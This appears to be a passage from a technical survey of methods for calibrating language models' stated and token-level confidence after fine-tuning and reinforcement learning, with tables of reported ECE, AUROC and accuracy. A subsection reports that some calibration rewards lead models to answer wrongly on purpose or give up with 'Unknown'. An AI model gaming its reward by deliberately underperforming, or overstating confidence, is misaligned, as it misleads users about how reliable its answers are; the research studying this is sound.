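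Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, start from the problem that a single temperature fitted to whole responses can leave a model overconfident about the words that carry the answer. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word carries the answer, but the other words mostly determine the fitted temperature.

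Their method adds one transformer layer on top of the tuned model. At each position, the layer takes the model's last hidden state (the vector from which the model computes its logits) and outputs a number $\tau$. The method then multiplies all the logits at that position by $e^{\tau}$, which is the same as using a temperature of $e^{-\tau}$. As with a single temperature, this doesn't change the model's accuracy.

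The loss depends on whether the model's top token matches the example response. If it does, the loss is ordinary log loss with weight $1-\alpha$. If it doesn't, the loss pulls the probabilities towards an equal share for every token in the vocabulary, with weight $\alpha$. Suppose the top token is right with probability $a$. If the layer could set the probabilities freely, the best confidence for a large vocabulary would be approximately

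$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this confidence equals $a$, so the loss rewards calibration. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a token that is right 80% of the time would get a confidence of 0.73.

Xie and colleagues fitted the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of varied instructions answered by GPT-4, and tested it on three unrelated question sets. Each cell gives the ECE without correction, with a single temperature fitted on the same data, and with the added layer.

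| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

Much of the gain may come from the new loss. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, the added layer had an ECE of 0.226 when trained with plain log loss, only somewhat better than the single temperature's 0.270. Training it with the new loss reduced the ECE to 0.125. The comparison doesn't include a single temperature fitted with the new loss, which might have done nearly as well.

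Lower ECE also didn't always mean better probabilities. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the layer and the single temperature had almost the same ECE, but the layer's Brier score was worse, at 0.200 against 0.185. A likely reason is that using different temperatures for different questions changed their ranking by confidence and made it less informative. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B's Brier score after correction was 0.264, worse than the 0.218 it would have scored with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy of 32.2%.

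### The base model as a reference

If the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities might replace labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, first chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on a set of unlabelled questions. This made the tuned model underconfident.

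Matching a tuned model's average confidence to the base model's can leave the tuned model miscalibrated because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the base model gets 60% of the questions right with an average confidence of 0.60, and tuning raises accuracy to 70%. Matching leaves the tuned model's average confidence at 0.60, which is 0.10 too low. Where the models disagree, the base model's confidence is about its own answer and gives little information about the tuned model's answer.

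Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. With $p_i$ for the base model's probability of option $i$ and $q_i(T)$ for the tuned model's at temperature $T$, it minimizes

$$\sum_{x \,:\, \text{same answer}} \;\sum_i p_i(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x; T)}.$$

Luo and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreement pushes the temperature to infinity whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. The claim holds for two options but not in general. For example, if the tuned model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, the best temperature is about 0.67. In their experiments, though, fitting on the disagreements alone did drive the temperature very high.

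On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA cut the ECE of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 0.198 to 0.035, while temperature scaling with labels cut it to 0.036. On MathQA, labels mattered more for one model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, whose ECE was 0.075 with DACA and 0.030 with temperature scaling with labels.

The MMLU results are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and averaged the errors. Gemma 3 12B's average ECE fell from 0.237 to 0.086 without labels. Fitting with labels gave 0.097, but each subject had few labelled examples. Many subjects also have only 100 to 200 test questions. With 100 questions spread evenly over seven bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance. The fall is real, but most of the remaining error could be noise.

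DACA can also use a base model from another developer. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA with each of three small open base models. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and was lowest with Gemma 3 12B, the best calibrated of the three.

Another experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B after successive stages of post-training. ECE on MedMCQA rose from 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.251 after DPO, and was 0.252 after further reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO therefore made this model substantially more overconfident. DACA, which adjusts a single temperature, reduced the three values to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060.

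DACA's choice of questions is a weakness. A base model calibrated across all questions isn't necessarily calibrated on the ones where another model agrees with it. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, so the base model may be underconfident on those questions. The fit also leaves out the questions where tuning changed the answer.

### Aligning the intermediate layers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also try to use those questions in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. They convert the hidden state at every layer into probabilities for the options and measure how far the tuned model's probabilities differ from the base model's. The difference stays small at every layer when the two models end up with the same answer, but jumps at some intermediate layer when they end up with different answers.

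Their method, Dual-Align, takes these steps for each unlabelled question:

1. It finds the layer where the difference between the two models grows most.
2. From that layer to the last, it records the logit of each model's chosen option and applies a softmax across the layers. The entropy of the result shows how evenly the logits are spread over the layers.
3. It computes two losses. One is the gap between the models' final probabilities, as in DACA, and the other is the squared difference between their entropies.
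4. It weights the entropy loss by the size of the jump, so this loss counts for more when the models diverge sharply.

Dual-Align then uses the single temperature that minimizes the combined loss over all questions. If the tuned model's logits at three layers are 2, 4 and 10, nearly all the weight falls on the last layer and the entropy is 0.02. A temperature of 4 raises the entropy to 0.75. Matching the base model's higher entropy is therefore another way to measure how much the tuned model's logits have grown.

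Luo and colleagues interpret low entropy differently, as a sign that the model commits early and then stays equally confident. This interpretation doesn't fit their formula, because equal logits at every layer would give the highest possible entropy.

The table shows ECE for the tuned versions of three models.

| Model | Questions | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
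|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedMCQA | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MedMCQA | 0.269 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedMCQA | 0.371 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.069 |

Dual-Align came close to the labelled fit in half of these cases. Its search for the right layer may be unnecessary. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 0.028, while the full method gave 0.029 in one set of runs and 0.024 in another. The entropy loss matters more, since without it the ECE was 0.103.

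### Changing the reward

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence, and it proposes two ways to remove this bias during RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of better and worse responses. It makes two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, and trains the reward model to rank the high-confidence copy first when the response is the better of the pair and the low-confidence copy first when it is the worse.

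The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a response, computes the reward $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$ of past rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5).$$

A confidence of 0.9 brings a bonus of 0.4 if the response scores 0.5 above average, and a penalty of 0.4 if it scores 0.5 below.

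This removes the incentive to be confident about everything, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state full confidence when the expected reward is above average and zero confidence when it is below. A high reward also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Any good calibration must therefore come partly from training that stops well short of this optimum.

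The next table averages the results for Llama 3 8B over six question sets, with answers given directly.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% |

Both methods lowered ECE on all six sets, but the stated confidences remained nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C cut ECE from 0.425 to 0.349, but AUROC fell from 0.544 to 0.486, slightly below chance. Neither method greatly reduced the general quality of the responses. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 7.34 for the model before PPO.

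### Fine-tuning again on questions with known answers

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* further trains preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Its main method is called calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). In the reported experiments, CFT is ordinary supervised training that minimizes log loss on the correct answer letter, because adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference.

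Each cell below gives two ECE values, the first on 2,000 other questions from the same three sets and the second on 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that was not in the training data.

| Model | Before | One temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B, RLHF | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
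| Olmo 2 7B, DPO | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

CFT raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on the familiar sets and by 2 to 9 on ARC-Challenge. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, the CFT models' responses beat those of the original models 46 to 62% of the time, so CFT seems to have preserved most of the effect of preference tuning.

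A second version includes the calibration penalty and also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on the familiar sets from 62.3% to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, however, its accuracy was no better than CFT's, so the large gain was probably specific to the three question sets. Training on the calibration penalty alone pushed the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

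The paper attributes the second version's weaker calibration to a threshold, which it defines as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero ECE. It argues that models above this threshold can't be perfectly calibrated. But a model that is right 83% of the time would have zero ECE if it gave every chosen answer a confidence of 0.83, so high accuracy alone doesn't rule out perfect calibration. At most, the threshold describes what a particular network can learn through fine-tuning.

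### A separate estimate of correctness

The alternative is to leave the model's own probabilities alone and train an add-on to judge its answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, marked models' answers to questions from 16 data sets as right or wrong. They then trained a LoRA add-on to predict whether an answer to a given question was correct. A penalty kept the add-on's other predictions close to the original model's. Average ECE was 0.108 with the penalty and 0.299 without it.

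Training the add-on on 1,000 marked answers worked almost as well as using the full set of about 20,000. The add-on had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the prompting methods it was compared with. Confidence estimated from ten sampled answers was well calibrated but poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The model's stated percentages separated them better, but stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

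The add-on's success doesn't depend on information available only from the model being assessed. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original marks, the estimates got much worse but were still informative. The add-on had evidently learned both which questions are hard and how to check an answer. An add-on trained on Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than one trained on Llama 2 7B.

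### What each method needs and changes

| Method | Labels | Model access | Base model | Retraining | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Correct answers | Token probabilities | No | No | Unchanged | Little changed |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | Example responses | Logits and hidden states | No | One added layer | Unchanged | Mixed, judging by Brier scores |
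| DACA | None | Token probabilities | Yes, from any family | No | Unchanged | Little changed |
| Dual-Align | None | Every layer | Yes, its own | No | Unchanged | Little changed |
| PPO-M and PPO-C | Preference pairs | Weights | No | RLHF again | About the same | About the same, near chance |
| CFT | 3,000 correct answers | Weights | No | Yes | Slightly higher | Not measured |
| Separate estimator | About 1,000 marked answers | Text of the answers | No | A second model | Unchanged | Higher |

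The 2025 paper on DACA also reports a benefit for selective answering, because accuracy above any given confidence threshold was higher after calibration. However, a user could have kept nearly the same answers by setting a higher threshold on the original confidences, so this result doesn't mean that the model got better at identifying its mistakes.

In most of these papers, "restored" means that average ECE fell. None of the papers shows that a tuned model recovered its base model's probabilities. DACA and Dual-Align use those probabilities to choose a temperature, but a single temperature could reproduce them only if tuning had sharpened every distribution by the same factor and changed no answers. CFT teaches the model new probabilities from correct answers instead of trying to recover the base model's.

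### Corrections on new tasks

A correction is most useful if it works on unlabelled questions. Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature worked on three evaluations, but later results were less consistent. In the experiments with CFT, a temperature fitted on the three familiar sets reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge by 74% for Vicuna, 44% for Llama, 25% for Mistral and 12% for Olmo. ARC-Challenge is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because it has the same format as the training questions and covers similar science.

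Adaptive temperature scaling still lowered ECE in all nine cases of a harder test, in which it was fitted on general instructions and applied to trivia and exam questions. The improvement was uneven. Qwen 7B's ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254, and all three models still had an ECE of at least 0.165 on TruthfulQA.

DACA and Dual-Align fit and evaluate each temperature on questions from the same data set, so they do not test whether it transfers to other data sets. Transfer matters less for these methods because an engineer can refit the temperature on any new set of unlabelled questions. Refitting works for a hospital with a steady supply of similar questions. But a general chatbot receives a changing mixture of questions, and a temperature that suits the mixture overall may not suit any single type of question in it.

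Kapoor and colleagues' separate estimator transferred well in several respects. It did about as well on social science, which its training data hardly covered, as on other subjects. Estimators trained on open questions also worked on multiple-choice ones, but transfer from multiple-choice to open questions was harder. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), which is estimated from the question alone, transferred less well.

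### When the provider gives no logits

DACA worked on GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the option letters. If a provider returns only text, a user can estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times. This is expensive, and temperature scaling then fails where it is needed most, on questions where every sample gives the same answer. The estimated probability of that answer is 1, and no finite temperature can lower it.

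Asking the model to state its confidence takes less compute, and the stated confidence can be less inflated if the answer is presented in a new user message. The user can correct the remaining error with some labelled questions, but a correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence doesn't improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A separate estimator can add such information because it requires only the questions, the provider's answers and labels showing which answers are correct. Kapoor and colleagues propose using one for closed models, but their evidence that estimators transfer between models comes from small open ones. A 7-billion-parameter estimator may be much worse at recognizing the mistakes of a far more capable model.

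## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Preference fine-tuning rewards responses that people like. In mathematics and programming, a developer can instead check the final answer against a known solution or run tests on the code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response one point if it passes the check and none if it fails. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

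RLVR doesn't use a reward model, so it can't pick up a reward model's bias toward confident wording. But it also doesn't reward a model for reporting doubt. An answer that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$, whether the model states a confidence of 10% or 100%.

### Confidence under a correctness reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then measured the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and everyday reasoning. The last column gives an estimate of average confidence, calculated as before by adding ECE to accuracy.

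| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Six other sets | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Confidence seems to have risen by about 7 percentage points in both tests. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose much more than confidence did, and ECE rose on the other sets because accuracy hardly changed. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level, in both tests. The model never stated a confidence during this training, so the rise in confidence must be a side effect of other changes.

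Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report a similar rise for Qwen3 8B, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from a maths competition. They argue that the reward requires this, because the best model puts all its probability on one correct response. But any mixture of correct responses also earns the full reward, so their proof shows only that putting all the probability on one is among the best solutions.

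### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

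The last form shows both incentives. For any answer, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, while one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30%. Stating 100% confidence in the first answer would cut its expected reward to 0.20.

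The point for correctness is essential because without it, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, scores −0.24 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

The derivation describes the best possible model and assumes that the check on answers is accurate. It also assumes that the model can estimate $p$ and state any confidence level. A particular answer is either right or wrong, so $p$ means the chance of success given what the model can work out. The derivation does not guarantee that training will produce that model, or that calibration on the training questions will carry over to other kinds of question.

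The combined reward also makes a question's weight in training depend on the model's stated confidence. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, compared with one point more under RLVR. On a hard question where the model states 10%, the difference is only 0.2, which may weaken the incentive to solve it. Some versions of the training algorithm offset this by rescaling the rewards within each group, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

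### Results with the combined reward

The next table compares the combined reward with RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first one's answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
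| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Unlike temperature scaling, it also made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement in calibration transferred only partly to the other datasets, where the ECE was still high at 0.21.

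On maths, after training on 15,000 problems, the combined reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The second model, trained as a separate judge, matched it on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Training one model to both answer and judge its answers therefore isn't always better than training a separate judge, though it takes less compute to run.

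### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the formula can make the reward favour deliberate mistakes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a general test. A reward that makes honest confidence optimal never favours a less likely answer as long as a right answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as an equally unconfident wrong one. The combined reward passes because both earn zero. If the squared penalty is doubled, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. A model then gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With a log-loss penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

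The paper reports results for Qwen2.5 3B trained with these rewards. The table shows accuracy on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on parts of two maths datasets.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Combined reward | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
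| Squared penalty doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Log-loss penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Hybrid of squared and log-loss penalties | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On BigMath, however, the same reward did almost no harm, so a model doesn't always learn to give up this way. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they used log loss on HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter model.

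Removing the incentive to answer wrongly is not enough to protect accuracy during training. The hybrid reward removes it, but training with that reward still lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems by 20 points.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration if its right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

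Their proof of how to improve calibration treats accuracy as fixed, but calibration also improves when accuracy rises toward confidence. Suppose a model's right responses have a confidence of 0.95, its wrong ones have 0.85, and half of its responses are right. Its average confidence is 0.90, so it is overconfident by 0.40. If the share of right responses rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.91, but overconfidence falls to 0.31. In general, average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy when right responses replace wrong ones, because confidence lies between 0 and 1.

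Lowering a model's confidence can conflict with keeping it accurate. The model can lower its average confidence by writing fewer of the responses it is confident in, which are more often right. It would do better to write the same responses and state lower confidence in them. The combined reward gives a single score to the whole response, so it doesn't distinguish between these two changes.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and, separately, the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the response's own result (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses in its group. On five sets of maths problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while the combined reward reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. When Ma and colleagues kept DCPO's target but removed the separation, accuracy fell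 to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which is the most direct evidence that separation helps.

The model trained with the combined reward was 3.9 points less accurate than the RLVR model, which reached 60.4%. Much of that gap may come from the request to state a confidence rather than from the reward, because the same request lowered the RLVR model's accuracy to 57.4%. The remaining loss occurred only on the two hardest sets, and the combined-reward model was slightly ahead on the other three.

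DCPO is flawed too, because it scores confidence by its absolute difference from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. Minimizing the average absolute difference gives a confidence of 0.85, while minimizing the average squared error would give the correct 0.70.

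Other groups have since repeated the comparison between RLVR and the combined reward, in papers including *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The table gives their results on maths. The RLVR model's ECE is calculated from its stated confidence.

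| Source | Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, combined | ECE, RLVR | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
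| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

For Qwen3 8B, the effect on accuracy ranges from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of about one. An inherent conflict should reduce accuracy more consistently. The 7.4-point loss for the Llama model is too large to dismiss, but Lee and Lee recovered more than half of it by having the model also rate its reasoning and adjusting the reward's penalty according to that rating. ECE also fell, from 0.29 to 0.25.

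The length of training also matters. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under the combined reward peaked around step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. Some of that improvement may come from the drop in accuracy, because a calibrated model that gets most questions wrong can lower its Brier score by getting even more wrong.

The two goals can even help each other. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens and read confidence from their relative probability after the answer. This number is not sampled as text, so they can train it directly by gradient descent on its squared error. They also give more weight to responses whose result differs most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. In one maths run, accuracy was higher with this weighting than without it (75.3% against 72.1%) and ECE was lower (0.094 against 0.122). In their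 tests, DCPO kept its accuracy but had a higher ECE than the combined reward (0.217 against 0.159). Ma and colleagues ranked the two methods the other way round.

The conflict therefore seems to come mostly from how researchers optimize the two goals together. The models in these comparisons have at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the trade-off in the largest reasoning models is unknown.

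### Stated confidence before training begins

A better reward can only reinforce confidences that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from three models before reinforcement learning, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. The confidences clustered at a few high values whether the answers were right or wrong. During training with the combined reward, the model mostly shifted between a few common confidence values, and ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

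They explain this with the formula for the training signal. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns an expected reward of $u_i$, and the average over all values is $J$, then the push towards value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.5. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the training push towards 0.5 is about 0.002. If it states each value half the time, the push is about 0.05, or 25 times as strong. A model that almost never expresses doubt is therefore slow to learn to do so, even when expressing doubt would earn a higher reward.

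Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question, replace the stated confidence with a target like DCPO's, and balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state its confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
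|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Combined reward only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then combined reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone matched the combined reward's ECE on maths, but on general questions it made confidence less informative than before. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT gave the best ECE and AUROC on both maths and general questions. Running CalibSFT first also improved four other training methods, including DCPO.

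### Does longer reasoning help?

Earlier studies disagree about how reasoning affects calibration. Damani and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that slow thinking can improve reasoning models' calibration, and Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that deeper reasoning can make them more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. Short reasoning caught simple mistakes and improved calibration. Calibration was worst at moderate lengths, where the model had committed to an answer without testing it much. Long reasoning sometimes led the model to abandon a wrong answer, so accuracy rose and ECE fell again, though the model remained overconfident.

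In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, separate from its reasoning about the problem, before stating a confidence. Leaving out this analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore improved calibration far more than the analysis did.

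Fan and colleagues found that a similar analysis mainly improved accuracy. Without it, their model's accuracy on maths fell from 75.3% to 70.9%, while its ECE hardly changed. These results concern the confidence a model attaches to one response, not the confidence estimated from sampled answers, which written reasoning lowered in base models.

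## Whether calibration is independent of capability

The claim that calibration is independent of capability can mean that more accurate models are no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Whether more accurate models tend to be better calibrated depends on the measure and the test. The claim can also mean that a developer can change calibration without changing accuracy, which is true because temperature scaling does this, leaving every answer the same. Finally, it can mean that better calibration gives a user nothing that counts as capability, but better calibration can help a user even when no answer changes.

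### Accuracy and calibration across models

Ren and colleagues compared accuracy and calibration in 27 base models and 26 chat models on MMLU, and in 44 image classifiers on ImageNet. They were worried about "safetywashing", their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. This is easier to do when a safety measure rises and falls with capability, so they checked how closely each measure followed accuracy. The table gives rank correlations, where a positive value means more accurate models scored better on calibration.

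| Models | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base language models | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Chat models | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| Image classifiers | 15.2% | 98.5% |

They treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests they gave the chat models correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Using other question sets or tuning the temperature made little difference to the calibration results.

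The two measures disagree because the Brier score is the sum of squared calibration error and a refinement term that depends heavily on accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same confidence and is right with probability $a$, its refinement term is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Removing an RMS calibration error of 0.35 would lower the Brier score by about as much as this difference of 0.12. Ren and colleagues found that the chat models' RMS calibration error was on average 11.5 percentage points higher than the base models', and an error of that size adds only 0.013 to a Brier score. In a group that ranges from very weak to strong models, the ranking by Brier score therefore depends almost entirely on accuracy.

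The low correlations for RMS calibration error are uncertain. With 26 chat models, a measured rank correlation of 20.1% has a 95% confidence interval from about −20% to 55%, and that interval assumes the models are independent, which models from the same family aren't. A correlation near zero can also result from opposite trends that cancel out. Larger models had lower ECE in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but larger image classifiers had slightly higher ECE within most of the families Minderer and colleagues compared.

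Discrimination seems more closely tied to capability than calibration is. Kapoor and colleagues plotted both against accuracy for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models that answered MMLU questions without the answer options. When the models were prompted to judge their own answers, ECE didn't improve with accuracy, while AUROC improved slightly. When the options were included, the AUROC of token probabilities also rose with accuracy.

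*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared the calibration of people and models in live contests between teams of people and models. Each question revealed increasingly easy clues, and teams tried to answer as early as they could. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports something similar for 15 models and one human tester. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103. The human tester had a Brier score of 0.105 but was right only 70.5% of the time. The paper concludes that calibration and accuracy differ, which is probably true, but a Brier score is weak evidence for it. The tester must have made up for lower accuracy with better confidences. We can't tell from a single Brier score whether those confidences were better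 calibrated or just better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

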